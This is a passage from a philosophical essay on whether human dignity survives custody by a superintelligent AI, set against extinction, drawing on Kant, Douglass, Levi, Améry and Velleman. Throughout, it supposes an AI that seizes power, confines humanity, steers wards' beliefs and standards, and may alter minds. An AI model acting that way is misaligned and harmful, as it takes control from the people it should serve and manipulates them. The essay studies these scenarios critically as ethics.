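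The best reply is that a keeper can't give people political control and remain a keeper. It can give them food and medicine without losing any power, but giving them power over its decisions means giving up the final say. To bring them up to a serious threshold of political control, it would have to end custody or come close to it. Nussbaum's account of food and health shows that even the other capabilities require choice as well as supplies. *Inclusive Dignity* similarly suggests that if someone is capable of moral agency, making her happier in a way that bypasses her moral judgment may wrong her.

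This reply shows that provision isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the mothers in West Bengal would be worse off under the guardian than under an elected government. Nussbaum would say that justice requires both medical care and the vote, which is a reasonable demand of a government that could provide both. But if people could have only one, her theory would give them no basis for choosing.

### Whether dignity would depend on luck

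The opposite worry is that the account makes dignity too easy to lose. If dignity requires doctors, schools and elections, people who lack them through bad luck might seem to have less of it, and an AI could reduce everyone's dignity by taking these things away. The Stoics wanted to avoid this result, but Nussbaum objects that their view makes it unclear why anyone needs protection.

Nussbaum can reply that luck affects whether people live in a way worthy of their dignity, but not how much dignity they have. This answers most of the objection. However, she does not attribute equal human dignity to someone in a persistent vegetative state, because there seems to be no striving left. A bad enough accident could therefore still destroy a person's dignity.

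That consequence may be acceptable. Neal (2012) argues in *Not gods but animals* that to recognize human dignity is to value people because of their vulnerability, not in spite of it. In a passage that Formosa and Mackenzie quote, Nussbaum makes the related claim that a being who was not mortal and vulnerable could not have our sort of dignity (*Frontiers of Justice*, 2006). On this view, a superintelligence that could restore itself from backups might have some other kind of dignity, but not ours. People's dependence would also not be evidence that they were worth less, since being able to need help is part of what gives them their worth.

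People in custody might still resent being told that their lives aren't worthy of them. Nussbaum observes that some victims of injustice demand help from the powerful, while others insist that they have their pride and are complete in themselves. She understands the second response, because treating people as helpless can demean them. A woman who had never flattered the guardian, and had kept her promises and her sense of humour for forty years, could reasonably feel that the table left out what she was proudest of.

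## Self-respect and bearing under total power

That woman is proud of how she has behaved. Many people would say that her dignity consists in behaving this way, and that a ruler can punish her for it but cannot take her dignity from her. If so, people in custody keep something the AI doesn't control, at least as long as it doesn't alter their minds. But they can give it up, and life under a superintelligence might often tempt them to.

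The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect divides self-respect much as Darwall divides respect for others. People with recognition self-respect take their standing as persons seriously and consider some ways of acting beneath them. People with evaluative self-respect believe that they live up to their standards. Someone who has behaved badly may lose evaluative self-respect, but his shame shows that he still has standards, whereas a shameless man lacks recognition self-respect.

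### Kant on making oneself a worm

Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, treats servility as a breach of a duty that people owe to themselves. He thinks human beings have only an ordinary value as animals, like other products of the earth, but can demand respect from every other rational being as persons. Their insignificance as animals must not weaken their awareness of their dignity as persons. On this view, people who felt tiny beside a superintelligence would have no reason to cringe before it.

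Kant then gives several rules. People should not be anyone's vassal, let others trample on their rights with impunity, accept favours they could do without, flatter, or beg. He even thinks it unworthy to whimper in pain or to kneel in reverence for heavenly things, so he would probably have objected to kneeling to an AI. Etinson finds such rules largely absurd and compares them to old manuals of gentlemanly etiquette. People in custody couldn't avoid favours anyway, since the AI controls their food supply. But Kant's underlying demand, that people pursue their ends without cringing "as though seeking favor", is more reasonable, and even a prisoner can meet it.

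Kant's list ends with a warning that whoever makes himself a worm "cannot complain when he is then trampled underfoot." Kant also holds that we owe respect even to the vicious, so whoever tramples on such a person presumably still does wrong, even though the warning sounds as if people could forfeit their dignity by grovelling. Perhaps Kant means that the groveller loses only his standing to complain, as a habitual gossip can hardly object to gossip about himself, even when it is unkind. On that reading, the AI could not treat its wards' flattery as permission to mistreat them.

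Kant also discusses a case very like the guardian's, in which a lord looks after a serf paternally, according to the lord's own idea of what will make the serf happy. Kant denies that this is beneficence, because we can benefit other adults only according to their own ideas of happiness. He says that surrendering oneself to such a master and counting on his kindness would be "the greatest throwing away of one's humanity." Kant makes an exception for children and the mentally deranged, and the guardian would probably claim that this exception covers all human beings, because they are children compared with itself.

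*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes how people might make this surrender voluntarily. In its scenario, an AI far more intelligent than today's systems offers to spare people the fatigue of making decisions, and they become "happy slaves" who let it choose their dinners, jobs, partners and votes. Kant's criticism applies to anyone who accepts such an offer while still able to refuse, but not to people born in custody, who never surrendered anything.

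### Servile or merely prudent

Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973) starts from a puzzle. Something seems morally wrong with a Black man who thinks it is his place to give way to white people, or with a wife who believes her role is to serve her husband. Yet if they sacrifice only their own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to object.

Hill argues that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights. According to his *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), some don't know that they are anyone's equal, and others know it but value it less than they should. He bases his objection to servility on Kant's idea of respect for the moral law. If morality gives everyone equal rights, someone who takes morality seriously must take her own rights seriously too.

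On Hill's account, behaviour alone doesn't make someone servile. A man who bows and shuffles to stop the Ku Klux Klan from killing his children knows what the Klan owes him. Most submission to an AI that nobody can resist would be prudent in the same way. A ward who obeys because disobedience would achieve nothing, and who still thinks she is owed a say, is not servile. She would be servile if she thought the AI was entitled to rule her because it was cleverer, or if she knew it wasn't entitled to but would have given up her say for a nicer house.

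This assumes that she is owed a say. If the AI had a higher moral status that entitled it to rule, a ward who deferred to it would be right about her position. Hill's test is objective in that it depends on what rights people actually have. Some philosophers prefer a subjective test, on which people have self-respect if they believe they are not putting up with anything unworthy of them. The guardian's contented grandchildren would pass the subjective test but might fail Hill's, because nobody had ever told them they were entitled to anything more.

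Blaming them would be harsh. Liebow (2016), in *Internalized Oppression and Its Varied Moral Harms*, describes how people absorb the prejudices of those around them and come to doubt their own capacity to act. Liebow draws on the philosopher Sandra Bartky, who noticed that women affected in this way often attribute their doubts to a flaw in their own character and don't see where the doubts came from. Under the guardian, every important institution would teach children that human beings can't be trusted with final control. A child who came to believe this would have suffered an injury, not given up her humanity.

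*The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects the main arguments for excusing people whose circumstances made them servile. That seems fair in the case of a wife who has met women living differently and could learn from them. But the grandchildren of the first people in the guardian's custody would know of people living differently only from history books.

It can also be hard to judge from outside whether someone is servile. In *Huckleberry Finn*, the escaped slave Jim gives himself up to help a doctor treat Tom Sawyer, who has tormented him. Many readers think this shows Jim's moral superiority, but Hirji thinks it shows a lack of self-respect. Jim says he did it because Tom would have done the same for him, so the disagreement is partly about whether he believed that and had reason to. A ward who gave up her own comfort for the guardian's projects would raise the same doubts.

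### Douglass and the slave-breaker

Frederick Douglass was sixteen in 1834, when his owner hired him out to Edward Covey, a Maryland farmer known for breaking the will of slaves. Douglass writes in *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855) that Covey broke him with months of overwork and whippings. Douglass lost his wish to read and felt that he had turned into a brute. One August morning, when Covey tried to tie him up for another whipping, Douglass seized him by the throat. They fought for nearly two hours. Douglass says he tried only to keep Covey from hurting him, and Covey never whipped him again.

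Douglass thought the fight had revived his crushed self-respect. He wrote that he was still a slave in form but no longer in fact. He concluded more generally that a man without force lacks "the essential dignity of humanity" and that human nature "cannot honor a helpless man, although it can pity him".

Taken literally, this would mean that nobody in custody has any dignity, since they lack force. But Douglass can't have believed that the helpless are owed nothing. He also condemns his owners for leaving his grandmother to die alone in a hut after a lifetime of service, and she had never fought anyone. His remark about honour and pity suggests a narrower claim about appraisal respect, that people find it hard to admire someone who never resists. A slave may also find it hard to admire himself. On that reading, Douglass had lost his evaluative self-respect, and perhaps his sense of being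 anyone's equal, and regained them by fighting.

The fight changed more than Douglass's opinion of himself. He wondered why Covey never handed him over to the constable for a public whipping, and concluded that Covey was protecting his reputation as a slave-breaker, which brought him cheap labour. Because Covey depended on that reputation, a sixteen-year-old could win something from him. A superintelligence in full control would need nothing of the kind from its wards, so they would have no such leverage over it.

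Covey had called on an enslaved woman named Caroline to help him hold Douglass down. She was strong enough to do it, but she refused. Covey, who owned her but had only hired Douglass, beat her for it. Her refusal gained her nothing, and we know about it only because Douglass wrote it down.

### Washing without soap

The Italian chemist Primo Levi arrived at Auschwitz in early 1944. In *If This Is a Man* (1947), he recalls that within a week he had stopped caring about being clean. In the washroom he met Steinlauf, a man of nearly fifty who had been a sergeant in the Austro-Hungarian army, scrubbing himself vigorously but with little success because he had no soap. Levi thought this wasted strength, since they would be covered in dirt again within half an hour.

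Steinlauf scolded Primo Levi, arguing that because the camp was a machine for turning men into beasts, the prisoners must not become beasts. They had lost every right and would almost certainly die, but they still had one power, "the power to refuse our consent". They should therefore wash in dirty water, dry themselves on their jackets and walk upright, for the sake of dignity and not because the rules required it.

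Steinlauf thought that he had kept his dignity and that Levi was about to give his up. His way of keeping dignity requires no force and very little hope. The camp rules required prisoners to wash, and his view explains why washing could still be defiance in one man and mere obedience in another. A ward in the reserve case could likewise keep her hut tidy, although the AI would clean it for her, and refuse to perform for whatever was studying her.

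Levi was not fully convinced. He found Steinlauf's teaching good for Steinlauf but too neat for himself, and wondered whether it might be healthier to admit that he had no system. He also described men whom it could not have helped. Klug (2023), in *Humanity with dignity*, quotes Levi's account of Null Achtzehn, a prisoner known only by the last three digits of his number, who seemed "empty inside" and had perhaps forgotten his own name. It would be absurd to call this man servile, because the camp had left him unable to form any opinion of his rights.

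Survivors remembered being little more than hunger and fear, and Klug concludes from such testimony that people could not reliably keep or develop self-respect in the camps. By self-respect he means believing that one's plan of life is worth pursuing and that one can pursue it. He argues that this becomes impossible when people face death constantly, have lost the goods their plans required, and can make no new plan beyond staying alive. He thinks even the plan of the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who kept a life-affirming attitude in the camps, was mainly a way to survive. Because Klug says only that people could not keep self-respect reliably, his claim allows for exceptions such as Steinlauf. But if he is right, bearing depends on conditions that the keeper controls, and an AI could use hunger and fear to deprive most people of it without altering anyone's brain.

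The guardian's wards have time, safety and enough to eat, so they could make plans and believe in them. On Klug's account, people have more dignity the better they carry out their plans, so most of the wards would have a good deal of it. A woman who planned to help govern her country would have less, because the guardian holds all the power.

### Améry's blow

Jean Améry, an Austrian writer who survived Gestapo torture and Auschwitz, denied that people can hold on to dignity by themselves. "I don't know exactly what that is: human dignity", he wrote, in a sentence that Etinson uses as an epigraph. Améry observed that one person thinks he has lost it when he can't take a daily bath, and another when he has to speak a foreign language to an official.

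In another essay in *At the Mind's Limits* (1966), Améry took a firmer position, arguing that only society can grant dignity and that someone who insists he has it whatever others do or say is playing "an empty academic game" or is mad. He thought German society had withdrawn his dignity in 1935, when he sat in a Vienna café reading the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of citizenship. He understood the laws as a death threat. He saw dignity as the right to live, which society could take back.

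Améry also thought a degraded person could appeal against the verdict. In Auschwitz, a prisoner foreman named Juszek, who was much stronger than Améry, hit him in the face over a trifle. Améry hit him back and was badly beaten. "My human dignity lay in this punch to his jaw", he wrote. He was satisfied with himself afterwards, despite the pain.

These two thoughts are hard to combine. If society alone grants dignity, a punch that German society didn't notice can't restore it. Améry's answer is that revolt can convince society of a person's dignity, so the blow was one step in a long effort to persuade it. In a sense he succeeded, because later readers accepted his claim. But those readers belonged to a society that had outlived his persecutors, and people in permanent custody couldn't count on having such a society. They might still convince one another, as captives who go on treating each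 other as equals do. Améry's satisfaction, however, came before any reader had heard of him, which fits self-respect better than his theory that society grants dignity.

### Who lives to testify

All three accounts come from survivors who wrote well. Levi himself warned in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that "we, the survivors, are not the true witnesses", because those who had reached the bottom had died or come back mute. Null Achtzehn left no memoir, and we know Steinlauf's speech only through Levi, who admitted he had forgotten the exact words.

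Enslaved people who fought back and lost are missing for the same reason. In his first autobiography (1845), Douglass describes a man named Demby who ran into a creek to escape a whipping and refused to come out. The overseer counted to three and shot him. We can't know whether Demby felt that he had recovered his dignity. Douglass also wrote to persuade Americans to abolish slavery, and his 1845 account of the fight does not include the sentence about force and dignity. He added it ten years later, when he was famous.

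The testimony is therefore good evidence that some people can keep or recover self-respect under almost total power, but very weak evidence of how many can. It would be cruel to infer from it that those who broke should have tried harder.

### Patients who depend on others

Research on dying patients avoids part of this bias because it doesn't depend on who later writes a book. Harvey Max Chochinov, a Canadian psychiatrist, and colleagues studied 213 people with cancer whom doctors expected to live less than six months (*Dignity in the terminally ill*, 2002). The patients rated their sense of dignity on a seven-point scale, and the researchers also measured pain, independence in daily tasks, depression, hopelessness and the will to live.

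Only 16 of the 213 patients (7.5 per cent) reported that loss of dignity was a great concern. These patients were in more distress than the others, depended more on help and had less will to live. Concern about dignity was also associated with being in hospital, needing help to bathe, feeling that their appearance had deteriorated and feeling like a burden. Because the researchers questioned each patient only once, we can't tell from the study whether dependence made people feel undignified or despair made their dependence harder to bear.

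Reports of lost dignity are much more common among people who ask to die. Dutch doctors surveyed about euthanasia by van der Maas and colleagues (1991) named loss of dignity as a reason in 57 per cent of cases. Someone who read only about those patients would badly overestimate how often dependence feels like a loss of dignity.

Chochinov's group later asked 211 patients what could affect their sense of dignity. The two most common answers, each given by 87 per cent, were being treated without respect or understanding and feeling like a burden to others. In 2011 the group reported a trial that assigned 441 patients to dignity therapy, ordinary palliative care or a third kind of conversation. In dignity therapy, patients talk about what has mattered most to them and receive an edited transcript to leave to their families. Distress did not differ significantly between the three groups of patients,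 but those who had dignity therapy were more likely to report that it had increased their sense of dignity.

All these studies measure whether patients feel they have lost dignity. A transcript doesn't make patients any more able to bathe themselves, and if dignity is an inner worth, these patients never lost any. Feelings can also be mistaken. Some people may be ashamed of needing help although it isn't shameful, and others may feel good about themselves after betraying everything they believed in. But if dignity means living up to one's own standards, a person's feelings are fairly good evidence of it, because she knows those standards better than anyone else does. Al-Rawi's shame after Abu Ghraib is evidence of this kind.

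If the guardian's wards filled in Chochinov's questionnaire, they would probably report little loss. They would be treated politely and have little pain, and they could hardly be a burden to a machine with such resources, though they might feel useless. People in the reserve would probably score worse, because nobody there answers them. But the patients in Winnipeg mostly depended on other people, for months and not for life, and they could refuse treatment, so their calm is weak evidence of how permanent wards would feel. A guardian that wanted better scores could also offer everyone dignity therapy without giving up any control. In the altered-minds case, everybody might report no loss, and we could then learn nothing from the questionnaire about what the AI had done to them.

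### Defiance that cannot succeed

Douglass's resistance worked, but no resistance would work in superintelligent custody. In *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Boxill explains why people might protest anyway. Someone who pretends to be servile to stay safe may, after years, no longer be sure that he is pretending. He needs evidence that he still has self-respect, and protesting openly gives him some. The protest can do this without persuading or even reaching those in power.

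Boxill's argument fits custody well because the pretence would last a lifetime. A woman who has thanked the guardian politely every day for forty years might reasonably wonder whether she has come to mean it. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* adds that oppressive circumstances can give people good reasons to act in defence of their own worth, if others can legitimately interpret the act as a protest against attempted degradation. Améry's punch clearly qualifies, and Steinlauf's washing does too, though it needs a little explanation.

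Defiance may nevertheless do too much harm, including to other people. If the keeper cut everyone's rations whenever somebody protested, a ward who protested to reassure herself would be making her neighbours go hungry for the sake of her own reassurance. Even when nobody else is punished, Kant's rule against letting anyone trample on one's rights with impunity is impossible to follow for people who can't stop it. A sensible version would require only that they not pretend, to themselves or to those they trust, that the trampling is right. Steinlauf called this refusing consent, and a person can do it while obeying every order.

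Near the end of *If This Is a Man*, Levi describes the public hanging of a man who had taken part in plans for a revolt. Just before he died, the man shouted to the other prisoners that he was the last one. Nobody answered. Levi and his friend Alberto went back to their hut, too ashamed to look each other in the face. The man had probably kept his dignity in the sense at issue here. His defiance changed nothing in the camp, but it showed the others what they had lost, since they could still feel ashamed before him. That shame suggests they had lost less than Levi thought at the time.

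Under a superintelligent guardian, it isn't obvious what would count as defiance. Wards have no one to hit back, as Jean Améry hit the Auschwitz foreman Juszek, and boycotting the consultations might only remove what little influence people have. A ward who takes part in them to get a better hospital isn't servile. She might protect her self-respect more reliably by declining to call the arrangement self-government, even when everyone around her does, than by boycotting.

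### Conduct that a keeper can predict and steer

A superintelligence might know in advance who would protest, who would flatter and who would keep washing. Prediction alone doesn't seem to make people's conduct any less their own. A woman's friends may be certain that she will keep a promise, and their certainty is a compliment to her. It would be strange if the AI's equally confident prediction made her any less honest.

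The power to steer people is more troubling, even if the AI never uses it. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to do something and will manipulate him if he seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done anything else, yet he seems fully responsible. If Frankfurt is right, a ward who tells the truth for her own reasons is responsible for doing so, even if the keeper would have manipulated her had she been about to lie.

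If the keeper interferes, its method matters. Parents, teachers and friends also influence people, often by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. An AI that told a frightened man the truth about a danger would leave his courage intact. If it instead adjusted his hormones so that he felt no fear, it would deserve most of the credit for how calmly he faced the danger.

Derk Pereboom (2001) argues in *Living without Free Will* that manipulated and ordinary conduct don't differ in a way that makes people responsible for only the latter. He describes four versions of a murderer called Plum. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment; in the second, they only programmed him at the start of his life; in the third, a strict upbringing formed him; and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where everything has a cause. Pereboom finds no difference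 between neighbouring versions that could make Plum responsible in only one of them, so he concludes that Plum never deserves blame. If he is right, wards' conduct is no less their own than ours is, in the sense of deserving credit or blame, because nobody deserves either. People who reject his conclusion need to find a relevant difference between the versions. One plausible difference is whether the person can find out what is influencing her and resist it if she disagrees. People can sometimes do this with their upbringing, but hardly with an AI that anticipates their doubts.

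The guardian could also stage fights for people to win. Suppose it has read Douglass and concludes that its wards would be happier if they occasionally won a fight, so it arranges for an official to bully them and then back down. A woman who stood up to this official would show real courage, because she wouldn't know that he was going to back down. But she would be wrong to think that she had forced anyone to treat her better, as Douglass actually had.

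Over several generations, the guardian might shape people's standards as well as their opportunities by deciding which stories children heard and which habits their schools rewarded. As adults, they could consistently meet those standards and think highly of themselves. Human parents also choose their children's first standards, but children usually meet other families, and many later reject what they learned at home. The guardian's wards could compare themselves only with people in old books, and the guardian would control the libraries that held them.

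## What each account implies for comparing custody with extinction

People could one day have to choose between custody and extinction. If an AI seized power despite deterrent weapons of the kind Bales imagines, whoever held the weapons could either submit to custody or kill everyone. People already in custody would face a slower version of the choice when they decided whether to have children. A government that funds safety research also has to judge which outcome is worse.

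Judging that one outcome is worse doesn't settle what anyone may do to prevent it. Five deaths are worse than one, but a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use the visitor's organs to save five patients. It also matters how extinction comes about. An AI that killed everyone would wrong each of its victims, assuming it could wrong anyone, while an asteroid would wrong nobody. People might also die out because they chose not to have children or because the AI had sterilised them.

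### Keeping people with dignity in existence

Anyone who thinks dignity survives custody seems to have a simple reason to prefer custody to extinction:

1. In the guardian and reserve cases, people keep their dignity.
2. After extinction, nobody has any dignity.
3. As far as dignity is concerned, a world in which someone has it is better than a world in which nobody does.
4. So, as far as dignity is concerned, custody is better than extinction.

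The second premise might be false. Kant attributes dignity to every rational being, human or not, so if the AI were rational in his sense, some dignity would survive our extinction. Someone who cared only that the world contained dignity would then have no reason to mind if the AI replaced humanity altogether. Most people would mind a great deal, which suggests that they don't value human beings as a means of keeping dignity in the world.

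The third premise is even more doubtful. In the *Groundwork*, Kant writes that we must think of rational nature as an end "never to be acted against", not as "an end to be effected". A new hospital is an end to be effected, because it doesn't exist yet and people who want it have a reason to build it. A person already exists, and her worth limits what others may do to her. Similarly, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to increase the number kept.

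J. David Velleman applies this idea to the number of people. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), he argues that dignity calls for respect, and only once it exists. We must respect the people there are, but their worth doesn't oblige us to make sure there are as many people as possible. If it did, the keeper in the reserve case could honour human dignity by breeding more captives, and ten billion people in reserves would be better in terms of dignity than one billion free people.

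Two other passages in the *Groundwork* give the argument more support. While explaining what a categorical imperative presupposes, Kant says that without rational beings "nothing at all of absolute worth would be encountered anywhere". This makes an empty world sound like a loss, but he doesn't say that we must keep things of absolute worth in existence. In a footnote, he also describes the realm of ends, his ideal community of rational beings, as something that doesn't yet exist but that people could make real through their conduct. People who have this aim have a reason to want somebody to carry it on. Those in the reserve could still try to live together under laws they all accepted, and Kant holds that those laws bind each of them even if others don't cooperate. This seems a better reason to prefer custody than the third premise, because it doesn't depend on the number of people. But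 it wouldn't favour human beings if a rational AI could carry on the project as well as they could.

### Killing everyone and having no children

If dignity requires respecting the people who have it but not creating more of them, how humanity ends matters more than whether it ends. An AI that killed everyone would violate the dignity of each person it killed. If people freely stopped having children, the last of them might be lonely in old age, but nobody's dignity would have been violated, because people who are never conceived have no worth to disrespect. If the AI sterilised everyone, it would violate the dignity of the living by overriding their control of their own bodies, but would not wrong the children they never had.

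Freely chosen childlessness injures nobody's dignity, whereas even the guardian's gentle custody may injure everyone's every day. Someone might conclude that, as far as dignity is concerned, dying out is better than living in custody. Custody could even look worse than a massacre. Killing eight billion people would create eight billion victims, while keeping humanity in custody would create that many in every generation. Killing is a much graver wrong than unwanted supervision, but if custody lasted long enough, the smaller wrongs might add up to more.

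That conclusion rests on the same mistake that the keeper makes in breeding captives, but in reverse. Respecting people is different from trying to minimise the number of times anyone disrespects them. If it were the same, every couple would have a reason not to have children, since someone will eventually treat any child badly. Inner worth gives people one objection to custody and another to being killed, but no way to weigh one objection against the other.

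Love may give us reasons that respect does not. In *Beyond Price*, Velleman writes that respect mostly restrains us from interfering with people, whereas love involves us in their lives. He describes becoming deeply interested in lacrosse and Morris dancing because his sons had taken them up. He thinks it makes sense to want the people we love to use their powers of choice as fully as possible, in whatever pursuits they choose. Loving people who are alive now therefore gives us a reason to want them to go on living, even in custody, while they still have things they want to do. If they want grandchildren, it also gives us a reason to hope they have them.

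This reason for preferring custody is limited because it comes from particular people who are in the middle of their lives. Velleman thinks we probably can't love people we have never met, so nobody could choose for all humanity out of love for each member of it. A decision-maker could at most ask what someone who loved these people would accept on their behalf.

### A life without rank or opportunities

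A second argument goes the other way. It resembles the slogan that it is better to be dead than a slave, but it concerns whole populations:

1. A human life is worth living only if the person has equal rank and all the central capabilities.
2. People in custody lack at least one of these.
3. So their lives are not worth living.
4. A world in which nobody's life is worth living is no better than a world without people.
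5. So custody is no better than extinction.

The first premise rests on confusing a life that meets the demands of dignity with a life worth living. Nussbaum's threshold is a standard for what a just society must provide. Florence Nightingale lived her whole life below it, but nobody infers that dying as a child would have made no difference to her.

Velleman's distinction between value in a person and value for a person explains the confusion. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, he adopts Darwall's view that what is good for someone is whatever it is rational to want for her sake. He observes that people who hate themselves often stop caring whether their lives go well, because they no longer think that they themselves matter. A person's good therefore matters only because the person does, and her dignity is this more basic value. Velleman adds that we should usually defer to a woman about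 whether her life is worth living, because she knows most about it and because liking or disliking parts of it can help make them good or bad for her. But her opinion about whether she has dignity carries no more weight than anyone else's, since she has dignity as one person among others.

If a woman in the guardian's care thinks her life is good, she is therefore probably right, whatever her rank. The guardian may still disrespect her, but that doesn't show that her life is worthless to her. Enslaved people had the lowest legal rank, and they still married, raised children, told jokes and mostly tried to stay alive.

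It would also be insulting to tell people in this position that they might as well not exist. Velleman describes a dinner he attended when he was beginning a year of chemotherapy. Another philosopher there defended his right to live and die smoking instead of quitting and merely surviving. Velleman was offended, and compares the feeling to overhearing an anti-Semitic remark by someone who doesn't realise that he is Jewish. The smoker had treated his own death as a loss that enough pleasure could make up for, and so had denied a value that everyone at the table shared. A campaigner who said that life without self-government was no better than extinction would similarly insult many people, including those who live today under governments they can't vote out.

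We have less reason to defer to people's judgment about their lives if a keeper has shaped that judgment. If liking something can make it good for someone, the AI could improve people's lives just by adjusting their tastes. But Velleman argues that happiness is part of a person's good only because it is one of the things she pursues, and that her good consists mainly in using her capacity to choose and pursue ends. The guardian's wards do fairly well by that standard, since they can become poets or lacrosse players. People in the reserve do less well, and people in the altered-minds case have almost none of this good, even though they are content.

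The second argument is therefore most plausible in the altered-minds case. If only rational agents are persons, an AI that had altered everyone would have left no persons, though human bodies lived on. But that alone wouldn't make the result exactly as bad as extinction, because the altered humans' lives might still go well for them, as a dog's life can even though a dog isn't a person.

The argument still fails if we use the capability account to rank the outcomes. An AI that killed everybody would deprive them of all ten capabilities, while the guardian deprives them of far fewer, so custody is clearly the smaller loss for people already alive. Children who are never born don't fall below any threshold, because a just society owes capabilities only to people who exist. The account therefore gives living people a reason to fear being killed but doesn't settle whether humanity should continue.

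### Death before dishonour

A third argument appeals to honour instead of welfare:

1. An honourable person would rather die than live in servitude.
2. Custody is servitude.
3. So an honourable person would rather die than live in custody.
4. Humanity should choose as an honourable person would.
5. So humanity should choose extinction over custody.

Kant supports the first premise in his discussion of punishment. He considers the Scottish rebels who tried to restore the Stuarts in 1745. Some, such as Lord Balmerino, thought they were doing their duty, while others acted out of self-interest. Kant says that if the court had let each of them choose between death and penal servitude for life, the man of honour would have chosen death, because he values his honour more than his life, and the knave would have chosen servitude, because he thinks even a shameful life is better than none. Kant uses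 the example to argue that death is the fairest sentence for the whole group, since the honourable man will find it mild and the knave will find it harsh. He isn't recommending death to either of them.

The rebel's servitude would be shameful partly because it is punishment for a crime. People in custody have committed no crime, and any shame in their situation belongs to whoever put them in it. Caroline, the enslaved woman who refused to help Covey hold Frederick Douglass down, lived in servitude without dishonour. The second premise is therefore true only if we ignore the kind of servitude Kant had in mind.

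Even if a woman in custody did prefer death, Kant would not allow her to kill herself. He argues that someone who commits suicide to escape a burdensome condition uses a person merely as a means of keeping his condition bearable until the end of his life. The man of honour, by contrast, only chooses between two sentences that a court offers him. If the AI offered people the same choice, they could perhaps choose death as he did, but Kant's example does not justify bringing about their own deaths.

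Velleman allows more than this. He agrees that suicide is wrong if someone commits it just to gain benefits or escape harms. Our welfare matters only because we matter, so people who destroy themselves for its sake resemble misers who make themselves miserable for money, although money is only useful for making people happy. But he doesn't object to every choice of death. *A Right of Self-Termination?* concludes that death may be justified when someone "cannot sustain both life and dignity". Likewise, librarians destroy tattered books and honour guards burn tattered flags out of respect for them, and we bury corpses so that they don't become an affront to the people they once were.

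Velleman means the dignity of a rational nature, which he says has nothing to do with social status or keeping up appearances. His account therefore doesn't support comparing humanity in custody to a tattered flag, as a supporter of the third argument might. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a patient's pain is so bad that her whole life is focused on it. Kamm thinks such pain can outweigh the great value of being a person. Velleman replies that it has already undermined the patient's rational agency, because she can no longer choose any aim except relief. A keeper that tortured people might undermine their agency in this way, but the keepers in the guardian and reserve cases do not.

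The argument is more plausible for someone who knows the AI is about to alter her mind. Suppose a woman learns that it will permanently remove her capacity to reason in a week. Velleman interprets "death with dignity" as death "while dignity is still mostly intact", before it deteriorates further and irreversibly. On his view, she might be permitted to die before that happens, and could do so out of respect for what she is, not just out of fear.

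Even this conclusion is disputable. A blog post about a talk by Velleman, *Suicide and the End of Persons* (2006), questions whether we can separate a person from her interests as his argument requires, and why he exempts suicide for the sake of dignity. If destroying a person for the sake of her welfare is confused, destroying her for the sake of her dignity may be equally confused, since her dignity exists only in her. Velleman can reply that respect, unlike concern for welfare, need not leave anyone better off.

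Hershenov raises a different problem for Velleman's treatment of severe mental decline. If a disease has greatly reduced a patient's rationality, it has also reduced the value that depends on rationality, and there may not be enough of that value left to justify her death. The woman who dies a week early avoids this problem, but she destroys a capacity that is still fully intact. And if the AI could later restore what it had taken, her loss would not have been permanent.

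### Choosing death for other people

Even if the woman is right to choose death for herself, it doesn't follow that she may choose it for her neighbours. The ancient historian Josephus describes people who did make that choice for others. In about 73 CE, when a Roman army was about to capture the fortress of Masada, the rebel leader Eleazar ben Yair persuaded the defenders to die rather than become slaves. The men killed their wives and children and then one another, and 960 people died. Two women and five children survived by hiding.

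Historians disagree about how much of this happened. In Josephus's account, Eleazar's speech could at most have given each man a reason to end his own life, but no authority to end his daughter's. The women who hid evidently disagreed with the speech, and the children were too young to judge it. An official who destroyed humanity to save it from custody would be doing to billions of strangers what those fathers did to their families.

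Kant's example doesn't support the official either, since it contains knaves as well as men of honour. Kant thinks the state may execute a knave for rebellion, but not because some other man would rather be dead. Velleman isn't sure he would forcibly stop a suicide he thought wrong, because someone else's wrongdoing doesn't automatically give him permission to step in. It would be strange if other people's willingness to live in custody gave anyone permission to kill them.

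The comparison with flags also fails when we apply it to humanity as a whole. An honour guard that burns a tattered flag usually raises a new one, and the burning makes sense as part of a continuing practice. If somebody burned the last flag and killed the last people who knew what it meant, it would be much less clear that he had shown respect for anything.

Refusing to have children is the only way honour could lead to extinction without some people imposing it on others. Some enslaved women in the American South reportedly chewed cotton root to avoid bearing children into slavery. If every couple in custody independently refused to have children for a similar reason, humanity would die out. But an AI with the goal of maintaining a human population could grow children without anyone's cooperation.

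### The chance of regaining control

English law distinguishes between a title that is extinct and one that is in abeyance. A barony becomes extinct when no heirs remain. It falls into abeyance when several people have equal claims to it, and the Crown can later revive it for one of them. The barony of Grey of Codnor fell into abeyance in 1496, and the Queen revived it in 1989. A fourth argument relies on a similar difference:

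1. People in custody might regain their standing and their control over how they live.
2. Extinct people cannot regain anything.
3. If two outcomes are otherwise equally bad, the one that might still improve is better.
4. So, if custody is otherwise no worse than extinction, custody is better.

An AI with stored human DNA might be able to recreate the species, but it could not bring back the people who had died, so the second premise is true at least of individuals. The first premise is harder to defend, because by definition people can't resist custody. They could regain control only if the AI chose to give it up, broke down, or met something stronger.

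Philosophers' definitions of existential risk depend heavily on whether recovery is possible. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Bales quotes, includes extinction and any other event that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Permanent custody could qualify on both definitions, but temporary custody would not, however unpleasant it was. Belonging to the same category as extinction wouldn't make permanent custody equally bad. Bostrom's definition also covers artificial minds that originate on Earth, so human custody might not meet it if the AI went on to build a splendid civilisation of its own.

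Much depends on whether custody is permanent. Suppose people have a 0.1 per cent chance of regaining control in each century, whatever happened in earlier centuries. The chance that they are still in custody after 1,000 centuries is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that they have regained control by then is about 63 per cent. Even a tiny chance per century becomes a large one over enough centuries. But if the keeper can hold the chance at zero in every century, people will never regain control.

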